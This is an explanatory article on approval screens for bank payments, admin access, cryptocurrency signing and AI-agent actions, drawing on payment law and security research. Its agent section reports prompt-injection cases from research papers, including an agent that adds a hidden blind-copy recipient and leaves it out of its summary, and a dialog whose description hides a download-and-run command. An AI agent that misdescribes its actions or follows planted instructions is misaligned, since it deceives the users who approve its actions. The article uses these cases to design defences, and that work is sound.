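# Approval screens for payments, privileged access and AI-initiated actions, and how they resist social engineering

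## What an approval screen must show and where its contents come from

An approval screen is the display on which a person allows or refuses one specific action before it runs. Banks use them for transfers, and companies use them for granting administrator rights. More recently, makers of AI products have added them for when their software sends emails, makes purchases or runs commands for a user. The requester is the person, program or AI system that asks for the action, and the approver is the person who allows or refuses it.

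Suppose an employee asks the IT department for temporary access and types "routine maintenance" as the reason. The request is for full administrator permission, which lets its holder create accounts, reset other people's passwords and change security settings. The approver reads the reason, finds it sensible and presses Approve, thinking they have agreed to some maintenance when they have given the employee control of the company's systems.

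Microsoft's documentation for Privileged Identity Management, a service that hands out temporary roles in a company's directory of accounts, includes a sample record of a request waiting for approval. The record contains an identifier for the role, a scope of "/" (the whole directory), a duration of five and a half hours, and a justification that reads only "test". In the sample answer, the approver's reason is "Trusted User". This is placeholder text, so the instructions for a related product are better evidence. Microsoft's *Approve or deny access requests in entitlement management* tells approvers that they can decide "based on the information the requestor provided". It lists the person's name and organization, the dates, the business justification, and when the request came in and expires, but not what the access would let its holder do.

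A written reason works well enough when it comes from an honest colleague, but it exposes the approver to social engineering, which means deceiving a person to get past a security measure. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, includes in its entry for *social engineering* winning someone's confidence to obtain unauthorized access or commit fraud. An attacker who writes a convincing reason does not have to break any software, because the approver has real authority and uses it on the attacker's behalf.

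### Three sources for a field

A field on an approval screen can come from three places. The requester chooses the content of a requester-supplied field, such as a reason, an app name or a summary. Trusted software computes a system-derived field from the action that will run. An independently verified field is one that somebody or something has checked against a source outside the requester's control, such as the payee's bank. The fields in the sample record from Microsoft sort like this:

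| Field | Sample value | Source | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | "test" | Requester-supplied | What the requester chose to write |
| Role | An identifier | System-derived | Which permission the system will grant |
| Scope | "/" | System-derived | How far the permission reaches |
| Duration | 5 hours 30 minutes | System-derived | When the permission ends |
| Ticket number | Empty | Requester-supplied, until someone looks the ticket up | After the lookup, whether a record of the work exists |

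The requester chooses the role too, but it counts as system-derived because software copies it from the grant that will take effect. Unlike a typed reason, which isn't tied to anything, the displayed role always matches the grant, so a requester can't ask for one role and display another.

System-derived fields describe the action accurately but establish nothing beyond it. A payment screen can accurately show the destination account number without establishing whether the account belongs to the supplier or to a thief. Confirming who owns the account requires an independently verified field.

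The source of a field matters more than the number of fields. Suppose a designer, worried about the maintenance request, adds boxes for the project name, the affected system, the urgency and the expected result. A dishonest requester can fill in all four with plausible lies. The boxes all depend on the same person's honesty, so they fail together, even though they look like extra evidence. A single line that software computes from the grant, such as "Full administrator, entire directory", can contradict all four.

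### Why an AI agent is a requester like any other

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by sending email, making payments or running commands. Michael and Roesner (2026) write in *How Agents Ask for Permission* that agents "unavoidably conflate instructions and data". The owner's orders and the contents of an incoming email reach the model as the same kind of text. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by planting text in material the agent will read, such as a web page or a supplier's note, to change what the agent does.

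When Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026, four asked the user to make decisions at least some of the time. The fifth, ChatGPT's agent mode, offered no way to approve or deny its actions. Agents often write the text on the approval screen themselves. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) describes the approval dialogs of coding agents as narration, in which the person approves a summary that the agent produced.

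The agent's summary is a requester-supplied field, so it deserves no more trust than a stranger's claim of "routine maintenance", even though the agent works for the user. The same model chooses the action and describes it, so planted text that changes the action can also change the description. The model can also misdescribe its action without an attacker's involvement.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested 15 language models as approvers of an agent's request to send an email. The user had asked the agent to email a report to the user's boss. The agent, under an attacker's control, added a blind copy to an outside address and described everything about the email except that copy. All 15 models approved the request when they saw the agent's description, but refused it when they saw a card that trusted software had built from the email itself, with the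 agent's description at the bottom, labelled as untrusted.

The approvers here were models, so the result does not measure what people would catch. The card also held more fields than the description, so the test does not cleanly separate the effect of the information's source from the effect of its quantity. Still, a longer description would hardly have helped, because the agent would have written that too.

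A requester who controls the text can also imitate the other two kinds of field. Kodathala and colleagues tested a feature of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, that lets a tool's server ask the user a question. The software passed on the server's text unchanged, including lines that mimicked trusted labels while the money went to a different account. In another run, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical requests, and both went through after the answer "accept". The protocol's specification does, however, direct sensitive questions to a different mode. Kodathala and colleagues' own card puts names chosen by the agent in a separate section and labels the request's stated origin "asserted by the agent, not verified". The screen must show where a field came from for an approver to take that into account.

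Verification is also easy to fake. Kodathala and colleagues retell a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week exercise in which researchers attacked working agents. Two agents correctly distrusted an email, but then asked the owner's account, which may have been compromised, to confirm that it was genuine. When a check runs through a channel the requester may control, its result is one more field supplied by the requester.

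### Four questions for any screen

Knowing where a field comes from is most of the way to judging a screen. The rest comes down to four questions:

1. Is what it shows true?
2. Is it complete enough to decide on?
3. Does the approval cover only what the screen showed?
4. Will a person notice a mismatch?

A screen can pass any three of these and still be worthless because of the fourth.

An approval screen must describe the action truthfully. In Weng's example, the dialog reads "Apply the recommended editor settings", but the command underneath downloads a program from a stranger's server and runs it. Even if the approver is attentive and the approval covers only that exact command, the attack can succeed because the description is false. Weng built this example to test a prototype, but the weakness also exists in products. The security firm Checkmarx reported forged dialogs of this kind in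 2025. According to Weng, the vendors who received the report classed the problem as outside their threat models, the lists of attacks they undertake to defend against.

An approval screen can be accurate and still leave out a fact the user needs to make the decision. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. A vendor's note contains planted instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool is allowed, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is accurate. The deciding fact is where the file's contents came from, which was settled several steps earlier, so showing every detail of the action itself would not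 be enough. A complete screen has to show every fact the decision depends on, and which facts those are depends on what the user ruled out at the start.

The third question is whether an approval applies only to the action the approver saw, a property called binding. If the system records only that someone approved the paused task, a different payment can run under the same approval, even if the screen showed the original payment truthfully and in full and the approver read it carefully. Kodathala and colleagues found this gap in common frameworks for building agents. LangGraph and Agno, for example, ran whatever details were in the task's stored state when it resumed, so anyone who could alter that state after the approval could alter the action. Of the eight approval mechanisms they could measure on this point, four failed, one passed in part and three passed. European payment law addresses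 the same danger with dynamic linking, a rule that ties an authentication code to one amount and one payee.

The remaining problem is the approver's attention. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny requests from an agent, with 20 people on each of four versions of the screen. One version, a complete log, showed the user's original restriction, the exact details of the pending action and every earlier step in order, so anyone who read it closely could work out which requests broke the rules. The log helped, but people using it still approved 39 of 120 harmful requests (32.5 percent), compared with 55 percent for people using a conventional prompt that gave only a short description of the action.

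I would not carry that percentage over to a finance department, whose staff see real requests and answer for the losses.

The volunteers came from social media and had nothing at stake, so real approvers may be more careful. But repetition probably makes approvers less careful as requests pile up, an effect known as approval fatigue.

### What you see is what you sign

The first three questions predate AI agents. A digital signature is a calculation over the bits of a file, made with a secret key that only the signer should hold. It proves that the key signed those bits, but not that the person at the keyboard saw what they meant. In 1998, Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen named the missing requirement "what you see is what you sign", or WYSIWYS. *What is WYSIWYS?*, a page from Cryptomathic, where both men worked, describes it as being able to demonstrate that the text on the signer's device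 is authentic, and that the person can sign only if nobody has tampered with it.

Taken literally the slogan is wrong, as Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, point out. Nobody sees bits. The signer sees one possible picture of them, which software has drawn, and the recipient later sees another. Their repair is to compare the pictures. Write doc for the file, F_S for everything the signer's system does to turn it into a display, and F_V for what the recipient's system does. The requirement is then

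F_S(doc) ≡ F_V(doc)

where ≡ stands for "has the same meaning as", and it must hold at any later time and on any machine. The two displays need not look alike. A faxed order is still a valid order if the print is poor but legible and unambiguous.

An approved request usually goes to a machine, which interprets it by carrying it out, so the meaning shown on the screen must match the effect of the action. Weng adapts the signature requirement to agents on this basis and sets four conditions. Software outside the agent's control must produce the display from the real action (trusted rendering). The display must highlight the facts that matter for security, such as where data will go and what the action will irreversibly destroy. The agent must be unable to draw on the display or respond to it. No other action may run under the approval.

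These conditions cover truth and binding well. They cover completeness only in part, because a contract contains its own terms, but the deciding fact about report.csv was not in the request to send it. They do not cover noticing at all. Weng says that the aim is a faithful display and that whether people understand it is a separate study.

The condition about drawing and answering the screen is an old idea called a trusted path. NIST's entry for *trusted path* describes a mechanism through which a user communicates directly with a system's security functions. Only the user or those functions can activate it, and untrusted software cannot imitate it. For an approval screen, this means malware must not be able to cover the text or press the button. A "reply yes to continue" prompt in an agent's own chat window fails to protect either the question or the answer, because the agent writes the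 question and anyone who can post in the chat can answer it.

Ordinary computers make poor trusted paths. Josang and Alfayyadh (*Robust WYSIWYS*, 2008) argue that signing on a general-purpose machine is untrustworthy in principle, because it is so hard to establish that nobody has interfered with it. Using a separate device with its own screen does not guarantee security either. Blom, de Koning Gans and colleagues (*Designed to Fail*, 2012) examined a large Dutch bank's card reader, which had a display and keypad and plugged into the customer's PC. An attacker who controlled the PC could still get the bank card to sign transactions the customer had not approved.

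Passkeys, sign-in credentials that many people keep on their phones, have a related gap. Kodathala and colleagues note that the phone signs a challenge from the website without displaying what the challenge stands for. The person therefore sees whatever the web page shows.

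## Fields needed to approve a payment

Article 5 of Regulation (EU) 2018/389, on dynamic linking, requires the screen on which someone approves an online payment to show at least the amount and the payee. This works well against software that alters a payment on its way to the bank. It does almost nothing against a thief who persuades the payer to enter the wrong account number, so a payment screen needs other fields to guard against that.

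### Amount and payee under Article 5

For most online payments, a bank must check that the order comes from its customer by asking for two independent proofs, such as a password and a registered phone. The law calls this strong customer authentication. The check produces an authentication code, either digits that the customer copies or data that an app sends in the background. Article 5 sets four requirements:

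1. The bank makes the payer aware of the amount and the payee.
2. The code is specific to the amount and payee that the payer agreed to.
3. The code that the bank accepts corresponds to that original amount and payee.
4. Any change to the amount or the payee makes the code invalid.

The regulation leaves the method to the bank. One way is a calculation with a secret key k that the payer's phone shares with the bank. If a is the amount, p the payee and n a number used only once, the phone computes

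c = F(k, n, a, p)

and sends c to the bank. The bank repeats the calculation with the amount and payee in the order it is about to execute. If malware has changed €480 to €4,800 since the payer pressed Approve, the bank gets a different result and refuses the payment.

Malware might instead change the order before the phone computes the code. The code then matches the altered payment, and the payer can catch the change only by checking the phone's display, which should now show €4,800. For this reason, Article 5 also requires banks to protect the displayed information from tampering at every stage.

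These rules cover whether the details on the screen are true and whether the approval is bound to them. But they require only two fields, and a bank complies whether or not anyone reads them. Article 5 also does not specify whether the screen must identify the payee by name, account number or both.

The rule is harder to apply to batch payments. A company may send the bank 300 salaries in one file, and showing every payee on a phone is impractical. In a published answer to a question about the rules, the European Banking Authority said that the payer should be able to check the list if they wish, and that the bank must link the code to every payee on it. So the screen can show a total and a link to the names, and swapping one payee after approval still invalidates the code.

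A payee list that the approver can choose to open is a weak safeguard when the wrong account is already on it. A better screen would put at the top any payee whose bank details have changed since the last batch. Article 5 ties a batch's code to the total amount and the specified payees, but doesn't mention how much each payee gets. Read literally, it would let someone move €10,000 from one listed payee to another after approval, because neither the total nor the list would change. A designer should bind the approval to each payee and that payee's amount.

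The final amount is sometimes unknown when the customer approves a payment. The European Banking Federation, an industry association, gave the EBA the example of an online grocery order, where the customer approves a provisional sum before the shop weighs the goods at four in the morning. The Federation wanted to allow increases within the customer's reasonable expectations. It argued that a customer who has logged out cannot easily authenticate again, and that a second check would add no security.

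According to the EBA, if the final amount of a card payment exceeds what the payer agreed to, the bank must authenticate the payer again or decline the payment. If the final amount is equal or lower, the payment can go ahead on the original authentication code. The amount on the approval screen is therefore a maximum, so the screen should say "up to €90" rather than "€90".

### What the Payment Services Regulation changes

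The EU is replacing the directive behind these rules, but its successor, the Payment Services Regulation (PSR), was not yet law in early December 2026. The Council's voting results show that the member states adopted their position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). Parliament's economic affairs committee then backed the text by 45 votes to 2, and a vote of the full Parliament was provisionally scheduled for 14 December (The Paypers, *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028*, 2026). Blocking or changing the text at that vote would take more than half of all members, not just of those present.

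If the vote passes, most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, and its wider name check after 27 months. If the EU publishes it between mid-January and the end of March 2027, The Paypers expects the main fraud rules to apply between November 2028 and January 2029, and the name check between May and July 2029. Until then, designers have to work with Article 5 and the EBA's answers. A lawyer interviewed in Ifrim (2026), *The strategic impact of PSD3 and PSR*, says the package also puts into law some requirements that were previously only in technical standards and non-binding guidance.

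The biggest change for approval screens is the name check, which compares the payee's name with the account number before the payer approves. EU law already requires it for euro transfers, and the PSR extends it to all credit transfers. Under the compromise text that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in April, a payer's bank that omits the check or performs it incorrectly must refund the full amount if a defective transfer results. It can then recover the money from the payee's bank if that bank was at fault.

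It is less clear whether a mismatch will stop a payment. TechSpot's *EU strikes deal on new payment rules* reports, citing Parliament, that providers will have to refuse payments when payee checks reveal inconsistencies. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026), a summary of the text the Council adopted, describes the wider check but does not mention a duty to refuse. Designers should therefore not count on the bank to block a mismatched payment.

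The PSR also entitles consumers to a refund if a thief deceived them by posing as their own payment provider, as long as they promptly told the provider and the police and were not grossly negligent. Victims of investment or romance scams do not qualify. Neither do companies, so a finance department that pays a fake supplier gets no refund under this rule.

An explanatory passage in the Council's text says that a record of strong customer authentication should not necessarily be enough to prove that the payer authorised a payment. Another addresses a thief who activates the bank's app on their own phone, which would let the thief answer the customer's approval screens. It proposes a default delay of four hours before a newly activated app takes effect, with a warning to the customer through another channel.

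### The name and the account number

A bank routes a credit transfer by the recipient's account number, which in Europe is usually an IBAN (International Bank Account Number). Before banks checked names against account numbers, a payer could enter "Nordhafen Pumps" with a thief's IBAN and the bank would pay the thief. Legally, the bank had executed the order correctly, because the number identified the account. The name on the approval screen was text the payer had typed, often copied from an invoice.

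Dynamic linking does not help if the payer enters a thief's account number instead of the supplier's, because the bank then issues a code that is valid only for a payment to the thief.

Confirmation of Payee, which UK banks began to introduce in 2020, closes part of this gap. The EU's equivalent is Verification of Payee, and euro-area banks have had to offer it since 9 October 2025. 24 Chasa's *От януари банките проверяват на кого изпращаме пари*, a Bulgarian newspaper report, describes the steps. The payer enters a name and an IBAN. The payer's bank sends both to the bank that holds the account, which compares the name with its own record of the account holder. The result comes back before the payer approves the transfer. There are four possible results:

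| Result | What it means | What the payer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Match | The name agrees with the account holder's | Still decide whether the money is owed to this payee |
| Close match | The names differ slightly, and the payer sees the recorded name | Compare the two names and find out why they differ |
| No match | The names differ too much to count as close | Stop and contact the payee through details known beforehand |
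| Verification not possible | The payer's bank got no usable answer | Treat the name as unchecked |

This turns the account holder's name into an independently verified field. According to The Paypers' *EPC publishes version 2.0 of VOP matching guidance*, the European Payments Council, the industry body that runs the scheme, makes recommendations on transposed letters, initials, phonetic variants, trading names and abbreviations. The payee's bank still decides how much difference to tolerate and may apply its own criteria. The same small difference could produce a close match at one bank and no match at another, so a screen should show the names as well as the result.

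Trading names cause false alarms about honest suppliers. Market Business News' *EU banks outside the euro area face a January deadline* notes that a supplier may do business under a different name from the one on its bank account. The PSR addresses a related confusion that arises after payment. Merchants will have to make sure their trading name matches the name on customers' bank statements, according to a Council of the EU press release (2025). For supplier payments, a company can prevent many false alarms by recording the legal account name when it first takes on the supplier.

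### How much the name check helps

The Paypers' *Verification of Payee readiness by country* (2026) counted 2,806 providers in the scheme's register on 24 October 2026, of which 2,724 answered checks. In the euro area, 98 percent did. The register does not show how often names match or how much fraud the check has stopped.

Most of the evidence on behaviour comes from banks describing their customers. In Diena.lt's *Bankai įvertino naują mokėjimų gavėjų tvarką*, a Lithuanian news report from January 2026, SEB bank said that customers paying someone for the first time more often rechecked the account after a mismatch, but that most went ahead after a close match. Luminor bank said that saved payment templates with old company names or former surnames had caused warnings. Both banks gave impressions rather than counts, and both have an interest in making the service look useful. Still, their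 accounts suggest that if most close matches come from outdated templates and typing errors, people learn to ignore the warnings, including those caused by fraud.

None of the four results blocks a payment. A customer who proceeds after a warning and pays the wrong account may lose the right to a refund. Businesses can switch the check off for bulk files, which is convenient for payroll but also removes the check from supplier payments, which are often sent the same way. A company that does this should check the account names some other way before it approves the file.

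The payee's name can match the name on the account even when the payment is going to a thief. The Paypers' *Staying ahead of modern payment fraud*, an industry article, rates the name check as highly effective against honest mistakes but more limited against sophisticated fraud. Criminals use accounts in similar names, or mule accounts, which other people let them use. If a thief gives the payer the mule's real name and a plausible reason for paying that person, the name will match.

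The UK has had its check for longer, and people there still lose hundreds of millions of pounds a year to transfers they were tricked into making. Nobody knows how much they would have lost without the check, so these losses do not show that it fails.

### Invoices with changed bank details

The difference between a name and an account number causes companies the most trouble in invoice fraud. The approver sees an invoice from a real supplier, for goods the company ordered, with the correct amount. An accompanying email says that the supplier has changed banks. It may come from an address that resembles the supplier's, or from the supplier's own hacked mailbox. Only the account number is false, and it is the one field people cannot judge by reading.

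The FBI counts this under business email compromise, a category that also includes messages from supposed executives. Its complaint centre, IC3, recorded $3 billion in losses for 2025, second only to investment fraud. In 2024, the centre received 21,442 such complaints, with losses of close to $2.8 billion, according to Nacha's *FBI’s IC3 Finds Almost $8.5 Billion Lost to Business Email Compromise* (2025). That is about $130,000 per complaint. These figures exclude losses that victims did not report.

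KnowBe4's *FBI* (2026), a security-training company's summary of the FBI report, puts losses from AI-assisted cases in 2025 at more than $30 million, or about 1 percent of the reported total. The true share may be higher, because a victim often cannot tell whether software wrote an email. The approver needs the same fields however well the email is written.

Take a supplier invoice for €48,200. The supplier, Nordhafen Pumps GmbH, is invented. Its invoice arrived with an email announcing a new account, and a clerk updated the supplier's record two days ago. The finance manager now sees this payment on the approval screen:

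| Field | What the screen shows | Source | What the approver should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 48,200.00 | System-derived, from the payment order | Compare it with the invoice and purchase order |
| Currency | EUR | System-derived, from the payment order | Compare it with the order, and check that a name check was available |
| Account holder | Close match: "Nordhafen Pump GmbH" | Independently verified, by the payee's bank | Find out why the name differs from the contract |
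| Account number | New IBAN ending 4471, previously 0926 | System-derived, from the order and the supplier's record | Call the supplier on a number held before the change and have them read out the IBAN |
| Details last changed | Two days ago | System-derived, from the record's change log | Hold the payment until someone has confirmed the change |
| Changed by | A. Visser, accounts payable | System-derived, from the login | Ask what Visser checked, and with whom |
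| First payment? | Yes, to this account; 31 earlier payments went to the old one | System-derived, from the payment history | Disregard the 31 payments as evidence for the new account |
| Purchase order | Matches order 7718, goods received | System-derived, from the company's own records | Accept that the company owes the money, but not that this account should receive it |
| Reason given | "We have moved banks. Please pay by Friday." | Requester-supplied | Give it no weight as evidence |

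The amount, currency and purchase order are all correct, as they would be if a thief had copied a genuine invoice. They show that the company owes Nordhafen €48,200. Only information about the account could reveal the fraud, and a screen with just the amount and the supplier's name would omit it.

Only the supplier can confirm that the account ending 4471 is its own. The change log shows that Visser changed the record, but not whether Visser had a good reason. If Visser copied the number from the email, the trusted database now contains a number supplied by the requester. The date of the change matters because, without it, a number that a stranger sent two days ago looks just like one the company has used for years.

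A phone call to the supplier is enough to verify the account, provided the number comes from the signed contract or another record that predates the email. A number on the new invoice would reach the thief. If the supplier confirms the account, the screen should then show who confirmed it, when and on which number. If nobody can reach the supplier, the payment should wait, even if the email gives a Friday deadline.

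If the call costs €30 in staff time and would reveal the fraud, it is worth making whenever the chance of losing the €48,200 to fraud exceeds 30 / 48,200, or about 1 in 1,600. A recent change of account and a name that doesn't quite match surely put the risk above that.

If an AI agent had prepared the payment, its summary would go in the last row with the supplier's story. Payment formats for agents also have to keep the contents of that row separate from the other rows.

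### When the payer believes the story

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in the UK. The employee suspected fraud, but a video call with what looked like the finance chief and several colleagues removed those doubts. Everyone else on the call was a deepfake, a computer-made imitation of a real person's face and voice. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totaling about HK$200 million (US$25 million).

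Arup later said that none of its internal systems had been compromised. As far as anyone has reported, the money went where the employee sent it, in the amounts the employee entered. Dynamic linking protects payments from alteration, so it would not have stopped this theft. A name check could have raised a warning, unless the thieves had given the employee the names on the accounts.

More fields might not have helped either. A warning field is useful only when it is more common in fraudulent payments than in genuine ones. In terms of odds:

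odds of fraud after seeing the field = odds before × P(field | fraud) / P(field | genuine)

Suppose that 2 percent of a company's genuine payments go to a new account, and almost all fraudulent ones do. Seeing "first payment to this account" then multiplies the odds of fraud by about 50. But an employee who already believes a thief's story about a secret deal expects a genuine payment to involve a new account, no purchase order and an unusual amount. For that employee, a new account is almost as likely with a genuine payment as with a fraudulent one, so the field barely changes the odds.

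The main limit of an approval screen for payments is that a deceived payer may still approve the payment. European fraud data support this. According to Mondaq's *Reviewing EU Payments, Crypto-Assets And AI-linked Fraud Trends*, a law firm's summary of official reports, strong customer authentication materially reduces fraud, but scams in which the payer sends the money themselves contribute to the losses. Total reported payment fraud was about €4.2 billion in 2024.

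A company needs some rules that apply however convinced the payer is, because an employee who has just seen the finance chief on video can't reliably judge whether an exception is warranted. It can refuse any payment to a new account until someone has called the payee, or the executive who requested it, on a number from the company's own directory, with no exception for secrecy or seniority. The software should enforce this by keeping the Approve button disabled until the call is logged.

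### What a second approver adds

Many companies require two people to approve a large payment. This stops a dishonest employee, or a thief with one stolen login, from sending money alone. It helps against deception only to the extent that the two people can make different mistakes.

Suppose each approver would allow 30 percent of fraudulent payments. If their mistakes were independent, both would allow only 9 percent. If their mistakes are correlated, the figure is

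P(both allow) = m² + ρm(1 − m)

where m is the unsafe approval rate of each approver and ρ measures how strongly their mistakes go together, from 0 for independent mistakes to 1 for identical ones. With m at 0.3 and ρ at 0.8, the two together allow about 26 percent. The company has doubled the work and barely reduced the risk. The numbers are invented, but the effect is real whenever both people rely on the same source.

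In the Nordhafen case, both approvers might find "We have moved banks" reasonable, but they would be judging the same sentence, supplied by the requester. The second approver may also be less careful than they would be alone, because a colleague has already approved. People who jointly sign cryptocurrency transfers have the same problem when all their screens show the same false description.

It is better to give the two approvers different checks. The first uses company records to confirm that the goods arrived and the amount is right. The second calls the supplier to confirm the account, and must enter the result before seeing the first approver's decision. Neither should have changed the bank details or taken part in the call or emails that led to the request. If anyone edits the amount or account after the first approval, that approval should lapse, because otherwise the two people may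 approve different payments.

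## Approving cryptocurrency transfers the signer cannot read

No bank checks the payee's name on a cryptocurrency transfer, and nobody can reverse the transfer once the network has carried it out. Anyone who holds an account's private key, a long secret number, can sign transactions for it. People keep their keys in a wallet, which is a program or a small device, and the wallet's approval screen is often the owner's last chance to stop a loss.

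Companies with large holdings usually add two safeguards. A multi-signature wallet is a smart contract (a program on the blockchain) that releases money only after a set number of keyholders have signed. A hardware wallet is a device that keeps one person's key off their computer and has its own small screen and buttons. The signer reads about the transfer on a web page, then confirms it on the device. Malware on the computer can't draw on the device's screen, so in principle the signer has a trusted path.

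The device screen helps only if the signer can read it. Instructions to a smart contract reach the device as a long string of digits and letters, and a device that can't decode the string displays it as is. The signer then relies on the web page to explain the transaction and presses the button to approve it, which is called blind signing.

### What the Bybit signers approved

According to the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), North Korea stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a large cryptocurrency exchange, on or about 21 February 2025. The theft occurred during what Hacken's *Bybit Hack Investigation* describes as a routine transfer from Bybit's cold wallet, whose keys stay offline, to a hot wallet, which is connected to the internet.

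Bybit managed its cold wallet through Safe{Wallet}, a widely used multi-signature product, and required at least three signers. NCC Group's *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* explains that the signers reviewed what looked like a routine internal transfer. But the transaction they signed gave the attackers control of the contract that held the money.

The web page showed Bybit's signers false information, and their signing devices were little help. In the Ethereum Foundation announcement *Clear Signing*, Bruikman (2026) counts Bybit among the losses from blind signing and writes that separate signing devices often show accurate data that is hard to interpret without technical expertise. If that was true of Bybit's devices, the signers couldn't read the accurate data they needed to check the web page.

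Bybit (2025) said that two outside firms, Sygnia and Verichains, had found no sign of a compromise in Bybit's infrastructure. According to DL News, Safe said that Sygnia's report had found no vulnerabilities in Safe's smart contracts or source code. Both companies had reputations to protect, but their statements are consistent with each other. The signatures were correctly bound to the exact transaction that ran, but the signers had not seen that transaction.

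The number of signers made little difference because they all relied on the same web page. Like two payment approvers who read the same false email from a supplier, they were likely to make the same mistake. Requiring three keys is good protection against a different risk, the theft of one key.

For an independent check, at least one signer has to use another source to find out what the transaction does. That signer could decode the raw data on a separate computer, with software from a different supplier, and compare the result with the transfer the company intended to make. If the result is unreadable or unexpected, nobody should sign.

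The Bybit theft followed a similar one in October 2024 from Radiant Capital, a cryptocurrency lending service. The research firm Four Pillars discusses both as failures at the point of signature.

### How a device turns data into labelled fields

Under clear signing, the proposed remedy, the wallet decodes the transaction and shows its meaning before the person signs. An earlier Ethereum standard, EIP-712, took a step towards this by dividing a message into named fields, each with a type. A wallet receives, for example, a "spender" field containing an address and a "value" field containing a whole number, instead of an unbroken string. But in *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, Qin and Duan (2026) note that wallets typically print these fields as raw technical text, which overwhelms users.

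A field's data type alone doesn't show what its value means. *ERC-7730* (Castillo, Rein and colleagues, 2024) explains that the same whole number could be a percentage, a date or an amount of money, and that programmers choose function names for other programmers. The standard therefore adds a published file for each contract that specifies how the wallet should label and format every field.

Sourcify's *Introduction to ERC-7730* uses the example of sending one USDT, a token meant to be worth a dollar, to an account named vitalik.eth. The data for that transfer is 136 characters long and has three parts:

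| Part of the data | Before decoding | After decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Function | a9059cbb | Send |
| Recipient | 24 zeros, then d8da6bf26964af9d7eed9e03e53415d37aa96045 | To: vitalik.eth |
| Amount | 59 zeros, then f4240 | Amount: 1 USDT |

The wallet gets from the middle column to the last one in four steps:

1. It checks that the transaction is going to a contract that the description covers, on the right blockchain.
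2. It computes a short code from the function's name and types in the description, and looks for the same code at the start of the data. Here, "a9059cbb" means a transfer.
3. It splits the rest of the data into a recipient and an amount.
4. It formats each value and adds the label from the description.

The amount needs one calculation. Contracts store whole numbers, so a token has a fixed number of decimal places, d, and the wallet shows

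amount = v / 10^d

where v is the stored number. In ordinary notation f4240 is 1,000,000, and USDT has six decimal places, so the screen shows 1 USDT. If the wallet used 12 decimal places by mistake, a transfer of a million USDT would also appear as 1.

### Who writes and checks the descriptions

The values on a decoded screen are system-derived, because the wallet reads them from the transaction, but the labels come from someone else. Castillo and colleagues expect each application's developers to write its description, since they know best what their contract does. That makes sense for an honest application, but a dishonest developer can write a misleading description, like the employee who typed "routine maintenance". The format also lets the developer mark a field as never to be displayed, which can remove technical clutter but can also hide information the signer needs.

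The specification leaves vetting to auditors and other reviewers, who publish signed attestations that a description faithfully represents its contract. Each wallet decides which reviewers to trust. Anyone can submit a description to a public registry, and Sourcify warns that a listing there does not make a description "safe" or "approved". A label that nobody has checked is still the developer's claim, even when it appears on a secure device, but a competent reviewer's check makes it close to an independently verified field.

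A reviewer attests that the description is faithful, not that the contract is safe to use. The attestation can also go out of date, because many contracts let their owner replace the code behind a fixed address. Castillo and colleagues tell developers to update the description when the available functions change, but an owner could change what a function does while keeping its name and fields, leaving an outdated but convincing description in place.

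Some of the text on the screen comes from outside the description. Castillo and colleagues give the example of a worthless token named "USDT", or one with "to vitalik.eth" in its name, which would put a false recipient into the sentence "Send 100 USDT to…". They require wallets to warn about tokens the wallet can't identify. They also recommend that wallets show each field separately as well as in a sentence, and show where names came from.

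### Contracts without a description

When no description matches a function, Castillo and colleagues recommend that the wallet show a label such as "Unknown function" with the raw values. In practice, hardware wallets show the undecoded data and require the user to turn on blind signing, according to the developer guide *Add clear signing to your protocol with ERC-7730*. Someone who often uses new contracts will probably leave the setting on, and then the device won't stop them from signing the next transaction they can't read.

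A missing description is also ambiguous. The contract may be new, or reviewers may have withdrawn their approval after discovering that it steals money. In the *EIP-7730* discussion among the standard's developers, one participant argues that a wallet should refuse to decode anything without a valid attestation. Another replies that this isn't always enough and proposes a separate status, "removed - malicious". The second proposal is better for the approver, who needs to know whether to wait for a description or reject the transfer.

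Multi-signature wallets are a hard case for clear signing. The signer approves an instruction to the wallet contract, and that instruction contains a second one specifying what the contract should do. The device needs a description for each. If it has none for the inner instruction, or can't handle nested instructions, the specification allows it to show only a hash, a short, unreadable fingerprint of the data. Castillo and colleagues expect hardware wallets in particular to support nested instructions only in part at first.

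It is uncertain whether clear signing would have prevented the Bybit theft. A device that fully decoded the transaction could have shown the signers that they were handing over control of the wallet. A device that showed "Unknown function" would have helped only if the signers had a rule against approving unknown functions. Such a rule would have been little burden for a wallet holding $1.5 billion, because a transfer between a company's own wallets should never require an unfamiliar function.

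### Adoption in 2026

Ledger, a maker of hardware wallets, introduced clear signing in 2023 and later turned it into ERC-7730. Ledger concedes in *The Evolution of Clear Signing* that its close association with the format had become a bottleneck. The Ethereum Foundation took over as neutral host of the registry and launched the standard publicly on 12 May 2026. In November 2026 the specification was still officially a draft.

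Sourcify lists working implementations by the wallet makers Ledger, Trezor and Ambire, and a first round of attestations from the security firm Cyfrin. But support is uneven. Clear Signing's *Implement ERC-7730* warns that some hardware wallets may not handle the advanced features of version 2. Coin Insider's *Ethereum Foundation Launches “Clear Signing” Standard to Replace Unreadable Transaction Approvals* reports that adoption has no mandatory timetable.

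Neither Bruikman nor Sourcify says how many contracts have a description or what share of transactions devices can decode. Sourcify mentions the need to scale to millions of contracts and asks wallet makers what is holding them back. Companies choosing a device should therefore test it with the transactions they make, including multi-signature ones, and check what appears on the small screen.

### Whether people decide better with a decoded screen

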